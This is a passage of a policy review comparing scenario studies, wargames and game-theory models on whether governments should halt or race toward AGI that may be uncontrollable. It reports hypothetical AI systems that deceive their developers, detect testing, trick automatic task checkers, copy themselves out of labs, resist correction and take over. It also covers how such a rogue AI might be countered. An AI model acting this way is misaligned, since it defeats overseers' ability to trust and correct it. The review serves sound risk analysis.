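Barnett and Scher regard loss of control as the default result of building ASI soon. They argue that researchers cannot inspect the goals of advanced AI systems properly, let alone shape them reliably, and that solving the problem may take decades. They therefore assume roughly the same level of controllability in every scenario and vary what governments do.

In Off Switch and Halt, governments build the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI work worldwide, and eventually use them. In US National Project, the American government takes increasing control of domestic AI development and races to build ASI, hoping ASI will give it the power to stop everyone else. In Light-Touch, companies stay in charge, much as they are now. In Threat of Sabotage, great powers slow each other down by threatening to disable rival projects. Barnett and Scher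 rate four dangers in each scenario.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting tyranny or other harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

They list seven ways a US National Project could fail. China could overtake it, terrorists could obtain its technology, or a rival could start a war to stop it. Progress could run into limits on chips or methods. The AI could be misaligned, or the AI could fail to give the United States a decisive advantage. The government could also abuse the power it gained. If the project had a 90 percent chance of avoiding each failure, and the chances were independent, its chance of avoiding all seven would be about 48 percent.

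That sum overstates the danger in one respect, because some failures are much less harmful than others. A project that ran out of chips would leave the world without ASI, which Barnett and Scher would presumably welcome. Their argument about speed is harder to answer. A project has to slow down to notice that its AI is misaligned, and slow down further to fix it, but developers that don't slow down have an advantage in a race. The project would at least reduce the number of developers, and Barnett and Scher note that this could make a later halt easier if the project's leaders changed their minds.

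Barnett and Scher reject Light-Touch partly because they doubt that it can last. Companies cannot yet protect their models against theft by foreign states, and governments are unlikely to stay uninvolved once AI affects the military balance. Barnett and Scher also question some supporters' hope that defensive technology will keep ahead of new weapons, since biological weapons, for instance, seem easier to build than to defend against.

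Under Light-Touch, they also discuss a treaty that would let AI become more capable but forbid misaligned AI. They call such a treaty impossible at present because nobody can reliably tell the permitted systems from the forbidden ones. If they are right, governments would have to limit something inspectors can observe, such as computing power, and that limit would block some systems that people could have controlled.

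Threat of Sabotage requires AI projects to be secure enough to keep their models away from terrorists but vulnerable enough for rival states to monitor and disable the projects. Barnett and Scher worry that this balance could disappear if developers learned to build dangerous AI with fewer chips, since small projects are harder to find. Threats of sabotage could also escalate into war.

The ratings favour a halt partly because Barnett and Scher define it as global, collectively enforced and long enough for scientists to solve the problem, while they judge the National Project by everything that might go wrong with it. If the leading powers evaded the halt, as in The Corked Bottle, it would not deserve a "low" rating for loss of control. The risk of war would not be low either if other countries had to enforce the halt against an unwilling nuclear power. Barnett and Scher acknowledge that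 a halt would be difficult to implement, and that central control of computing could help an authoritarian government.

Barnett and Scher see too little political support for a halt today, so in the near term they want governments to create an off switch that keeps the option open. This could appeal to officials who think AGI is probably controllable but want a remedy in case they are wrong. Barnett and Scher suggest that the switch could have several levels, for different lengths of halt and different kinds of AI work, and that a first version might operate only inside the United States. They leave open who should control it and how many false alarms governments should accept to avoid missing a real danger.

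### The decision in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, centers on a decision much like the one a real government might face. A fictional American company called OpenBrain uses AI to automate its own research. Its researchers then find worrying but inconclusive signs that their most advanced system, Agent-4, is deceiving them. With a Chinese project only months behind, a committee of company leaders and government officials must decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

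In the race ending, the committee keeps using Agent-4 after some quick fixes. Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4's goals, people trust the new system with more and more power, and it eventually kills almost everyone. In the slowdown ending, the committee restricts Agent-4 and investigators catch it lying. OpenBrain shuts it down and goes back to weaker models whose reasoning people can read. The American government gives OpenBrain much of its domestic rivals' computing power, which preserves the American lead during the delay. OpenBrain then builds an obedient ASI, which leaves a small group of people with enormous power.

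Agent-4 is untrustworthy in both endings, so the committee that slows down is bound to be right. A real committee could give up months of its lead because a controllable system had made some strange mistakes, and never find out whether the delay had been necessary.

The slowdown also works because OpenBrain solves the alignment problem within months. Barnett and Scher think the research could take decades, in which case a pause of only months would postpone the disaster, not prevent it. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues say that the slowdown ending relies on optimistic technical assumptions and is not their recommendation. It is therefore weak support for a short pause, but it does show that one would require a clear lead, evidence that arrives in time, and a problem that researchers can solve before the lead runs out.

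### Studies that vary the speed of progress

Hobbs and colleagues consider how capable AI might be by 2030. According to the OECD's summary, their four scenarios run from stalled to accelerated progress and draw on expert opinion and a trial set of AI capability indicators. Officials could use them to estimate how soon they might face a decision about AGI, but not whether AGI could be controlled. Slow progress would give researchers more time to study control, though they might not use it well and the problem might have no solution.

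CFG's five scenarios vary in the speed and concentration of AI development. In one, Plateau, some control problems appear well below AGI. Companies train AI agents with automatic checkers, programs that decide whether an agent has completed a task. The agents often learn to trick the checker rather than do the task. In one ending, this helps cause a fall in investment, and society has time to adapt to useful but limited AI.

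The other ending shows how a disaster can lead governments to regulate the wrong thing if the aim is to keep AI under control. A company releases the weights of a powerful model with safeguards against malicious changes. By December 2027 a group of researchers has broken the safeguards, and criminals use uncensored copies to attack businesses and local governments. In 2028 the United States, the European Union and China hurriedly ban the open release of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The ban does not remove the copies already in circulation, and companies may still train stronger models if they keep the weights private. They soon do this and sell the models as protection against the attacks.

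A ban on open release is a reasonable response to misuse, but it would not stop a company from losing control of a private model. If the first major AI disaster involves misuse, governments may adopt strict rules and still be unprepared for AGI that nobody can control.

Amadori and colleagues concentrate on fast AI progress. They argue that once AI had automated most AI research, access to the best AI would decide almost everything, because the country with the best system would also improve it fastest. Suppose one country is three months behind another and both follow the same path of progress. If capability, on some measure, doubles every three months, the leader's AI is always twice as capable as its rival's. If progress speeds up to a doubling every month, the same three-month lead makes the leader's AI eight times as capable, so a rival that expects this has a strong reason to act early.

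Under these conditions they expect one of three outcomes: a single superpower gains dominance that no one can challenge, a losing superpower attacks before it is too late, or someone loses control of a powerful AI. Middle powers have little influence over which of these occurs, and must hope that a superpower wins without a major war, keeps control of its AI and afterwards respects their independence.

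Amadori and colleagues assume that countries fail to coordinate, so their model includes no coordinated halt. Their results describe what might happen without an agreement, so neither sceptics nor supporters of a treaty can cite them as evidence of whether one would work.

Amadori and colleagues are less certain about what would happen if progress stopped before AI could automate research. They warn that even weaker AI might undermine nuclear deterrence, concentrate power through automation or manipulate people on a large scale, and they think democracies and middle powers would be especially vulnerable. Middle powers that campaign for a policy-imposed plateau would therefore need other protections, because American or Chinese companies could automate much of their economies without building AGI.

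*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists. It follows American and Chinese choices through four phases: both countries seek AGI, one is about to get it, one has it, and both have it. It includes loss of control among five ways AGI could change the balance of power. The other four are economic growth, influence over information, new military capabilities and political effects.

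Its recommendations include an exercise to test when the United States might intervene to stop China from building AGI, and preparations to steal or copy the technology if China builds it first. Stealing the AGI is much riskier if nobody knows whether it can be controlled. The United States would have a second copy of a system that might be uncontrollable, and American officials would probably know less about its training than the people who built it. The theft could help the United States catch up with China but also increase the chance that one of the two countries would lose control.

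### Whether a halt comes before or after a disaster

Barnett and Scher suggest that governments might stop AI development because they foresee the danger, or in response to a warning shot, an incident frightening enough to change policy but small enough to survive, such as an AI copying itself out of its developer's computers and trying to gain power. After dealing with the emergency, governments would pause development for months or years while they prepared a longer moratorium. They would lift the moratorium only when they had justified confidence that development would not cause a catastrophe.

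To halt before any disaster, leaders would have to accept large sacrifices based only on arguments or laboratory evidence. Barnett and Scher call getting leaders to agree the most difficult hurdle. They suggest that the United States could stop first if it had a large enough lead, then use the time to negotiate with China. The United States would be giving up a lot by stopping, so doing it might persuade China that American fears were sincere. With a small lead or none, the two countries would probably have to stop together.

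A halt after an incident needs less foresight but more luck. Let *λ* be the average number of sufficiently alarming incidents per year, *T* the number of years until someone builds an AGI that escapes control, and *d* the number of years governments need to turn alarm into an enforced halt. If incidents happen at random and *T* is greater than *d*, the chance that a halt comes in time is

1 − e^(−*λ*(*T* − *d*))

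Suppose, for illustration, that such an incident happens on average once every five years and the uncontrollable AGI is five years away. If governments need two years to organise a halt, their chance of success is about 45 percent. If they have prepared and need only six months, it is about 59 percent. If the AGI is only three years away, preparation more than doubles their chance of success, from about 18 to 39 percent.

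Real incidents would not follow so simple a pattern. More capable systems might cause accidents more often, making a warning more likely, but a deceptive system might give no warning. The formula also assumes that every alarming incident leads to a halt, but Barnett and Scher point out that evidence some people find compelling leaves others unmoved. They fear that governments would respond with narrow fixes, and they propose safe demonstrations of dangerous behaviour so that the first convincing warning need not be a real emergency.

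### Hard problems that the scenarios separate

Mitre and Predd (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, another RAND paper, provide a useful checklist of what scenarios might omit. They warn that AGI could:

- produce a "wonder weapon" that gives its first owner a decisive advantage
- shift economic and military power between countries more gradually
- help people without expert training to build weapons of mass destruction
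- lead to artificial entities that act on their own and threaten global security
- make the world less stable while countries race towards AGI

Pavel and colleagues touch on all five problems but tend to give each its own scenario. China gains from a broad shift of power in Authoritarian Advantage, AI acts for itself in The AGI Coup, and fear of a rival's lead creates the crisis in Mushroom Cloud Computing. They give less attention to amateurs with dangerous weapons than MIRI's study does, where misuse is one of the four risks. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues focus mostly on one leading company and one foreign rival, so terrorists have little part in their main story.

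A real government would have to handle these problems together, and Mitre and Predd, like the Aspen Strategy Group paper, caution that a remedy for one can make another worse. Sharing AI widely to prevent a monopoly may help terrorists. Secrecy would keep the technology away from them but make rivals more suspicious. In a scenario with one main danger, a policy can look successful when it has only moved the risk elsewhere.

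The scenarios also tend to make turning points clearer than they may be in practice. In *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, Mitre and Predd describe the threshold of AGI as unknown and potentially unknowable. CNAS similarly warns that its four phases could blur together if nobody can observe when AGI emerges. A rule requiring governments to stop at AGI would then be of little use, because companies could argue for years about whether they had reached it. Officials would need a limit they could measure earlier, even if it matched the danger less exactly.

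Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, offer a plan for governments that cannot tell what course AGI will take. They advise the United States to avoid strategic disaster in any case, without planning to win the race or restrict AGI development. The United States would, for example, make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces. These measures could make a sudden attack less tempting. They would do little about an uncontrollable AGI at home, however, because the strategy leaves companies free to build one.

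### Whether scenario authors build in their conclusions

Critics can object that the conclusions of scenario studies reflect their authors' assumptions. Barnett and Scher believe that a halt is the most credible way to prevent extinction, and they give it the best ratings in their table. Amadori and colleagues rule out coordination and find that uncoordinated countries face domination, war or loss of control. Pavel and colleagues admit that any blind spots among their interviewees, who were mainly AI experts, may have shaped their scenarios.

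Detail makes the problem worse because it can make a story more convincing while making it less probable. Psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed this in the early 1980s with professional forecasters. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then be suspended. The second group gave the higher figure, although two events can never be more likely together than either is alone. A reader of *AI 2027* may make the same mistake about its long chain of named systems, stolen models and committee votes.

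Defenders of scenario studies usually say that scenarios test policies and do not predict the future. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from Britain's Government Office for Science, takes this position, and Pavel and colleagues set out the assumptions behind each scenario so that readers can challenge them. On this view, Barnett and Scher can reasonably assume that a halt works and ask what it would require.

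The reply is sound as long as the tests include conditions in which the favoured policy could fail. Even then, the choice of scenarios can decide the result. Suppose a government wants to minimise its greatest possible regret, where regret is the difference between the outcome it gets and the best it could have had. If it halts a controllable AGI, its regret is the lost benefit, *B*. If it allows an uncontrollable one, its regret is the resulting loss, *L*. When *L* is larger than *B*, halting minimises the government's greatest regret, however likely either case is.

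Suppose the government also considers a scenario in which AGI is controllable and trying to enforce a halt starts a war with losses of *W*. The regret from halting is then *B* + *W*. If that exceeds *L*, the government should allow AGI under the same rule, even though the evidence hasn't changed. Excluding the new scenario as too unlikely requires a judgment about probability, which the rule was supposed to avoid.

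GO-Science hopes that its scenarios will become a shared baseline across the British government. That would let ministries compare their plans, but they would all miss whatever the scenarios leave out. They could reduce this risk by asking critics of a policy to write some of the scenarios used to test it. For example, supporters of a halt might have to plan for secret cheating, and supporters of a national project might have to plan for an AI that passes every test and then escapes.

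Even a well-chosen set of written scenarios is limited for this subject because the reader learns whether the AI was controllable and can then easily see what the government should have done. The designers of a simulation game can keep that information from the players until they have decided what to do.

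## Simulation games and emergency planning studies

In a strategic simulation, teams play governments and companies, each with its own goals and limited resources. In every round they choose moves, such as funding research, restricting exports or negotiating a treaty. A moderator applies the rules, often rolling dice when the outcome depends on luck, and tells the teams what has happened. The next round starts from the new situation.

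### A game of Intelligence Rising in Paris

Intelligence Rising is a game about competition between the United States, China and AI developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris whose 12 players were former government officials, academics and AI researchers.

An hour into the session, the simulated year was 2026, and the United States and China were racing to build AGI because they expected the winner to gain enormous power. The American team blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator announced that this had made China more likely to invade Taiwan, which has chip factories.

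The game has a technology tree, a chart of possible advances in which earlier ones unlock later ones. Several breakthroughs put human-level AI within reach by 2027. No team spent anything on safety research that round, and the moderator warned that an AI catastrophe was only a matter of time unless a war came first. The teams still did not trust each other enough to cooperate. In 2027 one team deployed a powerful model without being sure that it was safe. The model improved itself, escaped human control through weaknesses it found in computer security, and eventually wiped out humanity with nanotechnology.

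That team faced much the same decision as a government that doubts whether AGI is controllable. The players made the choice themselves, but the rules made disaster likely, because the researchers who wrote them believe that extremely powerful AI will arrive within a few years and will probably be dangerous. Ross Gruetzemacher, the moderator, told TIME that he hoped players would leave with "a more visceral sense" of how fast things can go wrong. The game can give players that sense, but it is not a fair test of whether things would go wrong that fast.

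The American government has run similar exercises. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told TIME that in 2022 he started a planning process for the possible arrival of AGI. Officials from several departments met in the White House Situation Room and played out American and Chinese moves against each other. The details are classified and Sullivan would not say how the exercises ended, so most public evidence about such exercises comes from nonprofits and think tanks.

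### Patterns across repeated games

Over 43 games in four years, the facilitators of Intelligence Rising found that races between the teams were destabilising and that avoiding catastrophe depended heavily on international cooperation. Teams reached international agreements but often struggled to make them robust. Cybersecurity strongly affected the course of AI development, and an unexpected crisis could change it suddenly.

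These patterns are facilitators' observations, so they are more useful for finding weak points in an agreement than for estimating how often agreements fail. Even an exact count would leave wide uncertainty. If, hypothetically, teams had raced in 30 of the 43 games, the usual margin of error would be about 14 percentage points either way. That margin covers only chance differences between groups of players. It does not account for bias from rules that reward racing, which more games under the same rules would not reduce.

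The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts the future of AI, runs a tabletop exercise for groups on request. The scenario *AI 2027* drew on roughly 25 exercises and feedback from more than 100 people, so the scenario and the exercises are not independent evidence that a race will end badly.

In the AI Futures exercise, one person plays the AI and draws its goals from a range that includes aligned, misaligned and mixed goals. This models a government's uncertainty about the AI's goals better than a fixed story does, because caution can turn out to have been unnecessary.

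One player has described two sessions with different starting conditions. In the first, the American president's team was unusually competent and worried about AI. It led an international agreement to pause development for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. In the second, China was the competent and worried country, the other players acted as the group expected their real counterparts to act, and the AIs won easily. The player thought that China had much less leverage than the United States.

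Two sessions are weak evidence, but the contrast between them suggests that a halt depends on which government wants it as well as how strongly. The contrast is also consistent with the doubts in Ottawa about what Canada could achieve alone. Neither session tested whether a real American or Chinese government would want a pause, because the organisers assigned that goal before play began.

### RAND's rogue AI exercises

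RAND's exercises begin after control has been lost. The after-action report by Smith and colleagues (RRA4231-1) covers four sessions held over two months from spring 2025. It summarises what participants said and wanted, but does not measure whether any policy works.

In each two-hour session, 11 to 14 people played the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, in which senior American officials prepare advice for the president. A facilitator played the national security adviser, and there were no opposing teams. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials, 11 of whom were in the same session. The rest were analysts from RAND and other organisations.

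The participants first learned of a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, which had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks had occurred around the world, and nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the scenario, the government confirmed that autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents had spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories, but they did not communicate, and nobody knew their goals.

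Participants' advice in the first turn depended on who they thought was to blame. If they blamed China, they saw an act of war and wanted to prepare for a Chinese move against Taiwan. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted an international coalition that included China. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China and cooperate closely with it in the same week, so acting on a wrong guess could ruin its chance of responding correctly.

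Participants in all four sessions also doubted that the government could shut down the affected machines. They did not know which ones were most vulnerable, and the government would need help from the manufacturers, some of them foreign. Much of the expertise needed to analyse the AI was in private companies. Some participants looked for measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating suspect data centres and better protecting military communications.

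Once they knew the cause, all four groups wanted to counterattack but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. All four wanted to set up a back channel to China before any crisis. In two sessions, participants discussed what to tell the public and disagreed about whether civilians should destroy dangerous machines. Some thought the scale of the threat might justify it, while others feared people would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

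Some participants in every session wanted AI development to continue during the crisis because they expected to need AI for cyberdefence. A frightening incident might therefore not lead governments to halt AI, because it could convince one official to stop development and another to speed it up. Barnett and Scher's plan for a halt after a warning shot would have to overcome that second reaction.

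### What the players' choices can show

Exercises like RAND's are good at revealing gaps. Participants who want to shut down a power station's computers soon find that they don't know who has the authority to order it, which company to call or what else would fail. A written plan can leave such questions unanswered for years. Shamir and colleagues reported slow negotiations in the European exercises, another problem that a draft treaty might not reveal.

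A gap can be real even if only one group notices it. For example, participants in just one RAND session pointed out that a rogue AI would probably have compromised the telephone and internet systems that everyone else's plans relied on.

Evidence about what governments would do is much weaker. All four RAND groups wanted a back channel to China, but even if only half of all such groups would want one, all four would agree about one time in 16. The researchers also made small changes to the scenario between sessions. Players risk nothing and can race out of curiosity about what happens next, whereas a president who considered giving up a lead in AI would have to deal with voters, companies, allies and generals.

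The results of a race are even less reliable as evidence, because the designers set the odds. Let *c* be the chance of catastrophe in each round in which teams race without investing in safety. Over *n* such rounds, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (1 − *c*)^*n*

With five rounds, the chance is about 67 percent if *c* is 20 percent and about 23 percent if *c* is five percent. Players could make identical decisions in both games and leave with very different opinions about racing. A government in this position most needs to know the true value of *c*, which it can't learn from a game.

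Designers could reduce the problem by running the same game with several values of *c*, hidden from the players, and publishing the results. If teams raced just as often when told that disaster was likely, that would suggest that warnings alone would not restrain them. Smith and colleagues plan a different variation, in which future players might already be able to trace an attack or have better-protected infrastructure. Comparing those sessions with the first four could show which preparations change people's decisions, though not whether the preparations would defeat a real AI.

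### Emergency plans for loss of control

Before RAND ran its exercises, *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examined whether the American government was ready for such an emergency. It considered how the government would detect and respond to three hypothetical emergencies: loss of control, the theft of a powerful model by a foreign actor, and the use of a public model to develop biological weapons.

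One loss-of-control scenario begins with an AI that speeds up its developer's research tenfold. The AI can tell when it is being tested and may soon be able to break out of the company's computers. It sometimes tries to deceive people, but the attempts seem unmotivated, and it otherwise behaves like a helpful assistant. The evaluators do not believe they could tell if it was planning a larger deception. The company uses the AI anyway because it fears a less careful competitor will build something similar.

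Few published scenarios come closer than this one to depicting AGI that is not known to be controllable. The government's main weakness in it is that it doesn't find out in time. Some employees are worried, but they don't know whom to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously. National security officials have heard of the danger but consider it less urgent than China or AI-enabled weapons.

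Wasil and colleagues therefore focused on getting information to the government early. They recommended regular interviews with employees of AI companies, a hotline staffed by specialists, and auditors based inside the companies, modelled on the resident inspectors at nuclear plants. They also wanted a dedicated emergency unit, regular drills and a clearer division of responsibilities between agencies. In 2024 the National Preparedness Report, a federal review of readiness for disasters, did not include AI risks.

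They also recommended agreeing in advance on triggers, findings that would activate an emergency plan. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), the think tank behind the survey of American practitioners, has since developed a scale that could serve this purpose. In IST's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, level 2 covers isolated incidents in deployed systems or several research findings that point to the same problem. At level 3, incidents form a consistent pattern across different uses. Level 4 includes widespread incidents, measurable harm and evidence that a system is strategically hiding its behaviour. At level 5, controls have fundamentally failed and attempts to correct the system no longer work.

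Such a scale is most useful if control fails in stages. The researchers interviewed in IST's *Q&A* (2026) expect this, and compare it to going bankrupt, "Gradually, and then suddenly". If they are right, officials could tighten restrictions at level 2 or 3, when they can still switch systems off. But the scale depends on incidents that people can see, and a deceptive system like the one feared in the 2024 scenario could stay at a low level until it could resist correction.

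### Ways to stop a rogue AI that has spread

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers the worst case, in which an AI has spread around the world and threatens the survival of the American government or of humanity. It examines three options with global effect that the United States might be able to use quickly and on its own.

| Option | What it would do | Main problems | Vermeer's verdict |
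|---|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic pulse | Damage electronics and power grids with nuclear explosions in space | Uncertain effect, huge damage to society, risk of nuclear retaliation | Highly unattractive except in the most extreme circumstances |
| Global internet shutdown | Stop the AI from spreading and coordinating | Too many alternative routes, and people need the internet too | Formidable barriers, and unlikely to be fully effective |
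| Specialised AI tools | Compete with the rogue AI for computing power, or find and delete it | Nobody has built them, and they might escape control as well | Relatively more promising but highly speculative |

The pulse is a poor weapon for the purpose partly because buildings protect the electronics inside them, and data centres may protect theirs especially well. Vermeer estimates that covering even a tenth of the world's land with a strong pulse would take about 150 nuclear explosions. To other nuclear powers, this would look like a first strike. If the AI had backups or protected robots, the attack could also damage people's ability to fight back more than it damaged the AI.

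Shutting down the internet would at best contain the AI, and people would then have to find and remove it without using the internet. The network has hundreds of undersea cables, more than a thousand major connection points, and many private and satellite links. Some ways of disrupting it would remove services that help humans find websites, but a capable AI might not need those services.

A specialised "hunter/killer" AI would have to be capable enough to defeat the rogue system and still obey people. Vermeer thinks these requirements may conflict, because restrictions that keep the hunter safe could also make it too weak to win. Governments could give the hunter whole data centres, which may be an advantage if the rogue AI has to steal computing power from many scattered machines. But a government that had just lost control of one AI would have to trust another with powerful cyber weapons,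 with little time to test it.

Vermeer suggests using the three options in layers, since one might work if another fails. If each had an independent ten percent chance of success, at least one would work about 27 percent of the time. But the chances probably wouldn't be independent, because an AI clever enough to get around an internet shutdown is also more likely to defeat a hunter. The real chance would then be lower than 27 percent.

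### Whether prevention is safer than response

Vermeer concludes that the lack of good countermeasures makes prevention essential, and the RAND participants thought that preparing before a crisis was crucial. Both findings support Cass-Beggs and da Mota's view that it would probably be too late to contain a rogue ASI. The studies are not fully independent, because Vermeer also helped write the report on the RAND exercises, and Gruetzemacher, who moderated the Paris game, reviewed Vermeer's paper before publication.

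Vermeer's argument is strongest when the AI has already spread. He deliberately left out local measures that might work well in the first hours, such as cutting the power to a data centre. His paper shows that late responses are poor, but it does not assess how well any method of prevention would work.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) argues that researchers have focused almost entirely on prevention and alignment. It distinguishes incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. For the second kind, it recommends investing immediately in resilience to reduce the number of systems an AI could attack.

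A simple formula helps to compare the two approaches. Let *e* be the chance that an AI escapes control, and *g* the chance that people regain control if it does. The chance of a permanent loss of control is

*e* × (1 − *g*)

Suppose that *e* is ten percent and *g* is zero. Prevention that halves *e* reduces the danger to five percent, while a response plan that raises *g* to 20 percent reduces it only to eight. But if governments can agree only on weak preventive measures that lower *e* to nine percent, the response plan reduces the danger more. The formula also overstates the value of the response plan, because it counts a recovery as a success even when the losses are extreme.

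Strong prevention may be hard to agree on. In early 2025, 24 American experts assessed 11 kinds of legal and policy measures for RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*. They had limited optimism that most of the measures were feasible or desirable, and they became more sceptical over three rounds of questions. The findings suggested that comprehensive federal action was unlikely in the near term. However, the experts were judging what was politically possible, which a serious incident could change.

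Resilience would be useful even if nobody ever built a rogue AI, since backup systems for food, finance and health care would also help after an ordinary cyberattack or power failure. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that resilience and risk management should be core parts of a competitive national AI strategy, an argument that could appeal to officials who reject a halt. The forum post *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* argues that defences capable of stopping a superintelligence from doing harm would also protect people from a hostile state or company whose superintelligence obeyed orders. It is far from clear that such defences are possible, and a government that trusted them too much might allow an AI that it should have stopped.

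*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends better protection for model weights and training methods. Good security makes it harder for thieves to take a dangerous model or for the model to copy itself elsewhere. It also makes an emergency shutdown more likely to work, because operators can switch off their own computers but may never find copies on somebody else's.

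## What game theory says about racing, waiting and sabotage

Game theorists study choices whose results depend on what others choose. Like the designers of simulation games, they have to decide how dangerous a race is, but they state the odds, so readers can try different ones and see how the results change. They look for Nash equilibria, combinations of choices in which no player would gain by changing only its own choice, though the result can still be terrible for everyone.

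### Two states that can race or hold back

Suppose two states can each race to build AGI or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 0. Winning the race is worth 10 and losing it −10. If an AGI escapes control, there is a catastrophe and each state gets −100, whoever built the AGI. The chance of a catastrophe is *p* if one state races and *q* if both do. A state that races alone wins unless there is a catastrophe. If both race and there is no catastrophe, each has an even chance of winning.

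The expected payoffs are:

- for racing alone, 10(1 − *p*) − 100*p*, which equals 10 − 110*p*
- for holding while the other state races, −10(1 − *p*) − 100*p*, which equals −10 − 90*p*
- for racing against another racer, −100*q*

Small changes in the odds produce three different games.

| Chance of catastrophe | Both hold | Race alone | Hold while the other races | Both race | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
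| *p* = 5%, *q* = 8% | 0 | 4.5 | −14.5 | −8 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| *p* = 20%, *q* = 25% | 0 | −12 | −28 | −25 | Assurance game |
| *p* = 20%, *q* = 40% | 0 | −12 | −28 | −40 | Holding is always better |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by racing whatever the other does. If the other holds, racing yields 4.5 instead of 0, and if the other races, it yields −8 instead of −14.5. Both therefore race and get −8, although both would get 0 if they held. A promise to hold is worth little here unless breaking it carries a penalty.

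In the assurance game, neither state wants to race alone, because it would get −12 instead of 0. But a state that expects its rival to race will race too, because it would get −25 instead of −28. The game has two equilibria, one where both states hold and one where both race, so the states need confidence in each other more than they need penalties.

When *q* is 40 percent, a second racer adds so much danger that a state should hold even if its rival is racing.

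Racing alone is worthwhile only if *p* is below about nine percent. If catastrophe were valued at −1,000 instead of −100, the limit would be about one percent. Joining a race is different, because a state that holds back suffers the catastrophe too. If a second racer added no danger, so that *p* and *q* were both 20 percent, joining would have an expected value of −20 and holding back −28. With catastrophe at −1,000, joining would still be better, at −200 compared with −208. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) relies on the same assumption that the follower suffers the full harm if the leader fails to align its AGI.

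### When the states disagree about the danger

So far, both states have had the same estimates of *p* and *q*, but their estimates will probably differ if nobody knows whether AGI is controllable. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that even developers who try to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe.

Suppose an optimistic state estimates *p* at 5 percent and *q* at 8 percent, while a pessimistic state estimates them at 20 and 25 percent. The optimist expects to gain by racing whatever its rival does. The pessimist would hold if the optimist did, but it knows the optimist's estimates, so it expects the optimist to race and races too. By the pessimist's own estimates, joining raises the danger from 20 to 25 percent, and its payoff is −25 instead of the 0 it would get if both held. Both states reason correctly from their estimates, but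 at least one state's estimates are wrong.

If the pessimist put *q* higher, at 40 percent, it would stay out. The optimist would still race, but alone, which would be less dangerous than if both raced. The pessimist's expected payoff would then be −28.

A state often will not know what its rival believes, so it must estimate the chance, *c*, that the rival will hold. A state that puts *p* at 20 percent and *q* at 25 percent should hold if *c* is above 20 percent. A less worried state, with *p* at 10 percent and *q* at 15 percent, should hold only if *c* is above 80 percent. The less worried state therefore needs to be far more confident that its rival will hold before it should do the same.

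The more governments there are that could race, the more likely it is that at least one will decide that racing alone is safe enough. If each has an independent 20 percent chance of deciding this, the chance that at least one does is 36 percent with two governments and 67 percent with five. The government that races will also tend to be the one that most underestimates the danger. A 2020 survey cited in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of these programmes could have built AGI, but cheaper methods would let more of them try.

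Evidence that changes the optimist's mind may help the pessimist most. If the optimist raised its estimate of *p* from five percent to ten, racing alone would be worth −1 to it instead of 4.5, and it would no longer race if the pessimist held. Reassuring the pessimist further would achieve nothing, because the pessimist was already willing to hold.

### Why knowing more about a rival can raise the danger

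States can also choose how carefully to race. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled this choice for any number of teams:

- Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and *μ*.
- Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1.
- The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, builds the first AI.
- The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI succeeds. Otherwise there is a disaster.
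- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams.

When *μ* is large, skill matters more than risk-taking. When *e* is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues compared what happens when teams know no team's capability, only their own, or every team's. If *μ* is 2 and *e* is 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster.

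| Number of teams | Know nobody's capability | Know only their own | Know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest because teams cannot tell whether cutting corners would help them win. Once every team knows how far ahead or behind it is, the leading team chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. If *e* is 1, a team with a lead of 0.2 accepts an 80 percent chance of disaster, because a more careful choice would tempt the second team to overtake it, while a team with a lead of 1 or more can be completely safe.

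Openness is sometimes safer than secrecy. With two teams, when *μ* is 1 and *e* is 0.5, the chance of disaster is about 42 percent if the teams know each other's capabilities and 56 percent if each knows only its own.

This model has no luck in it, since the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added some. They kept the scores and gave one of two states a chance of winning equal to

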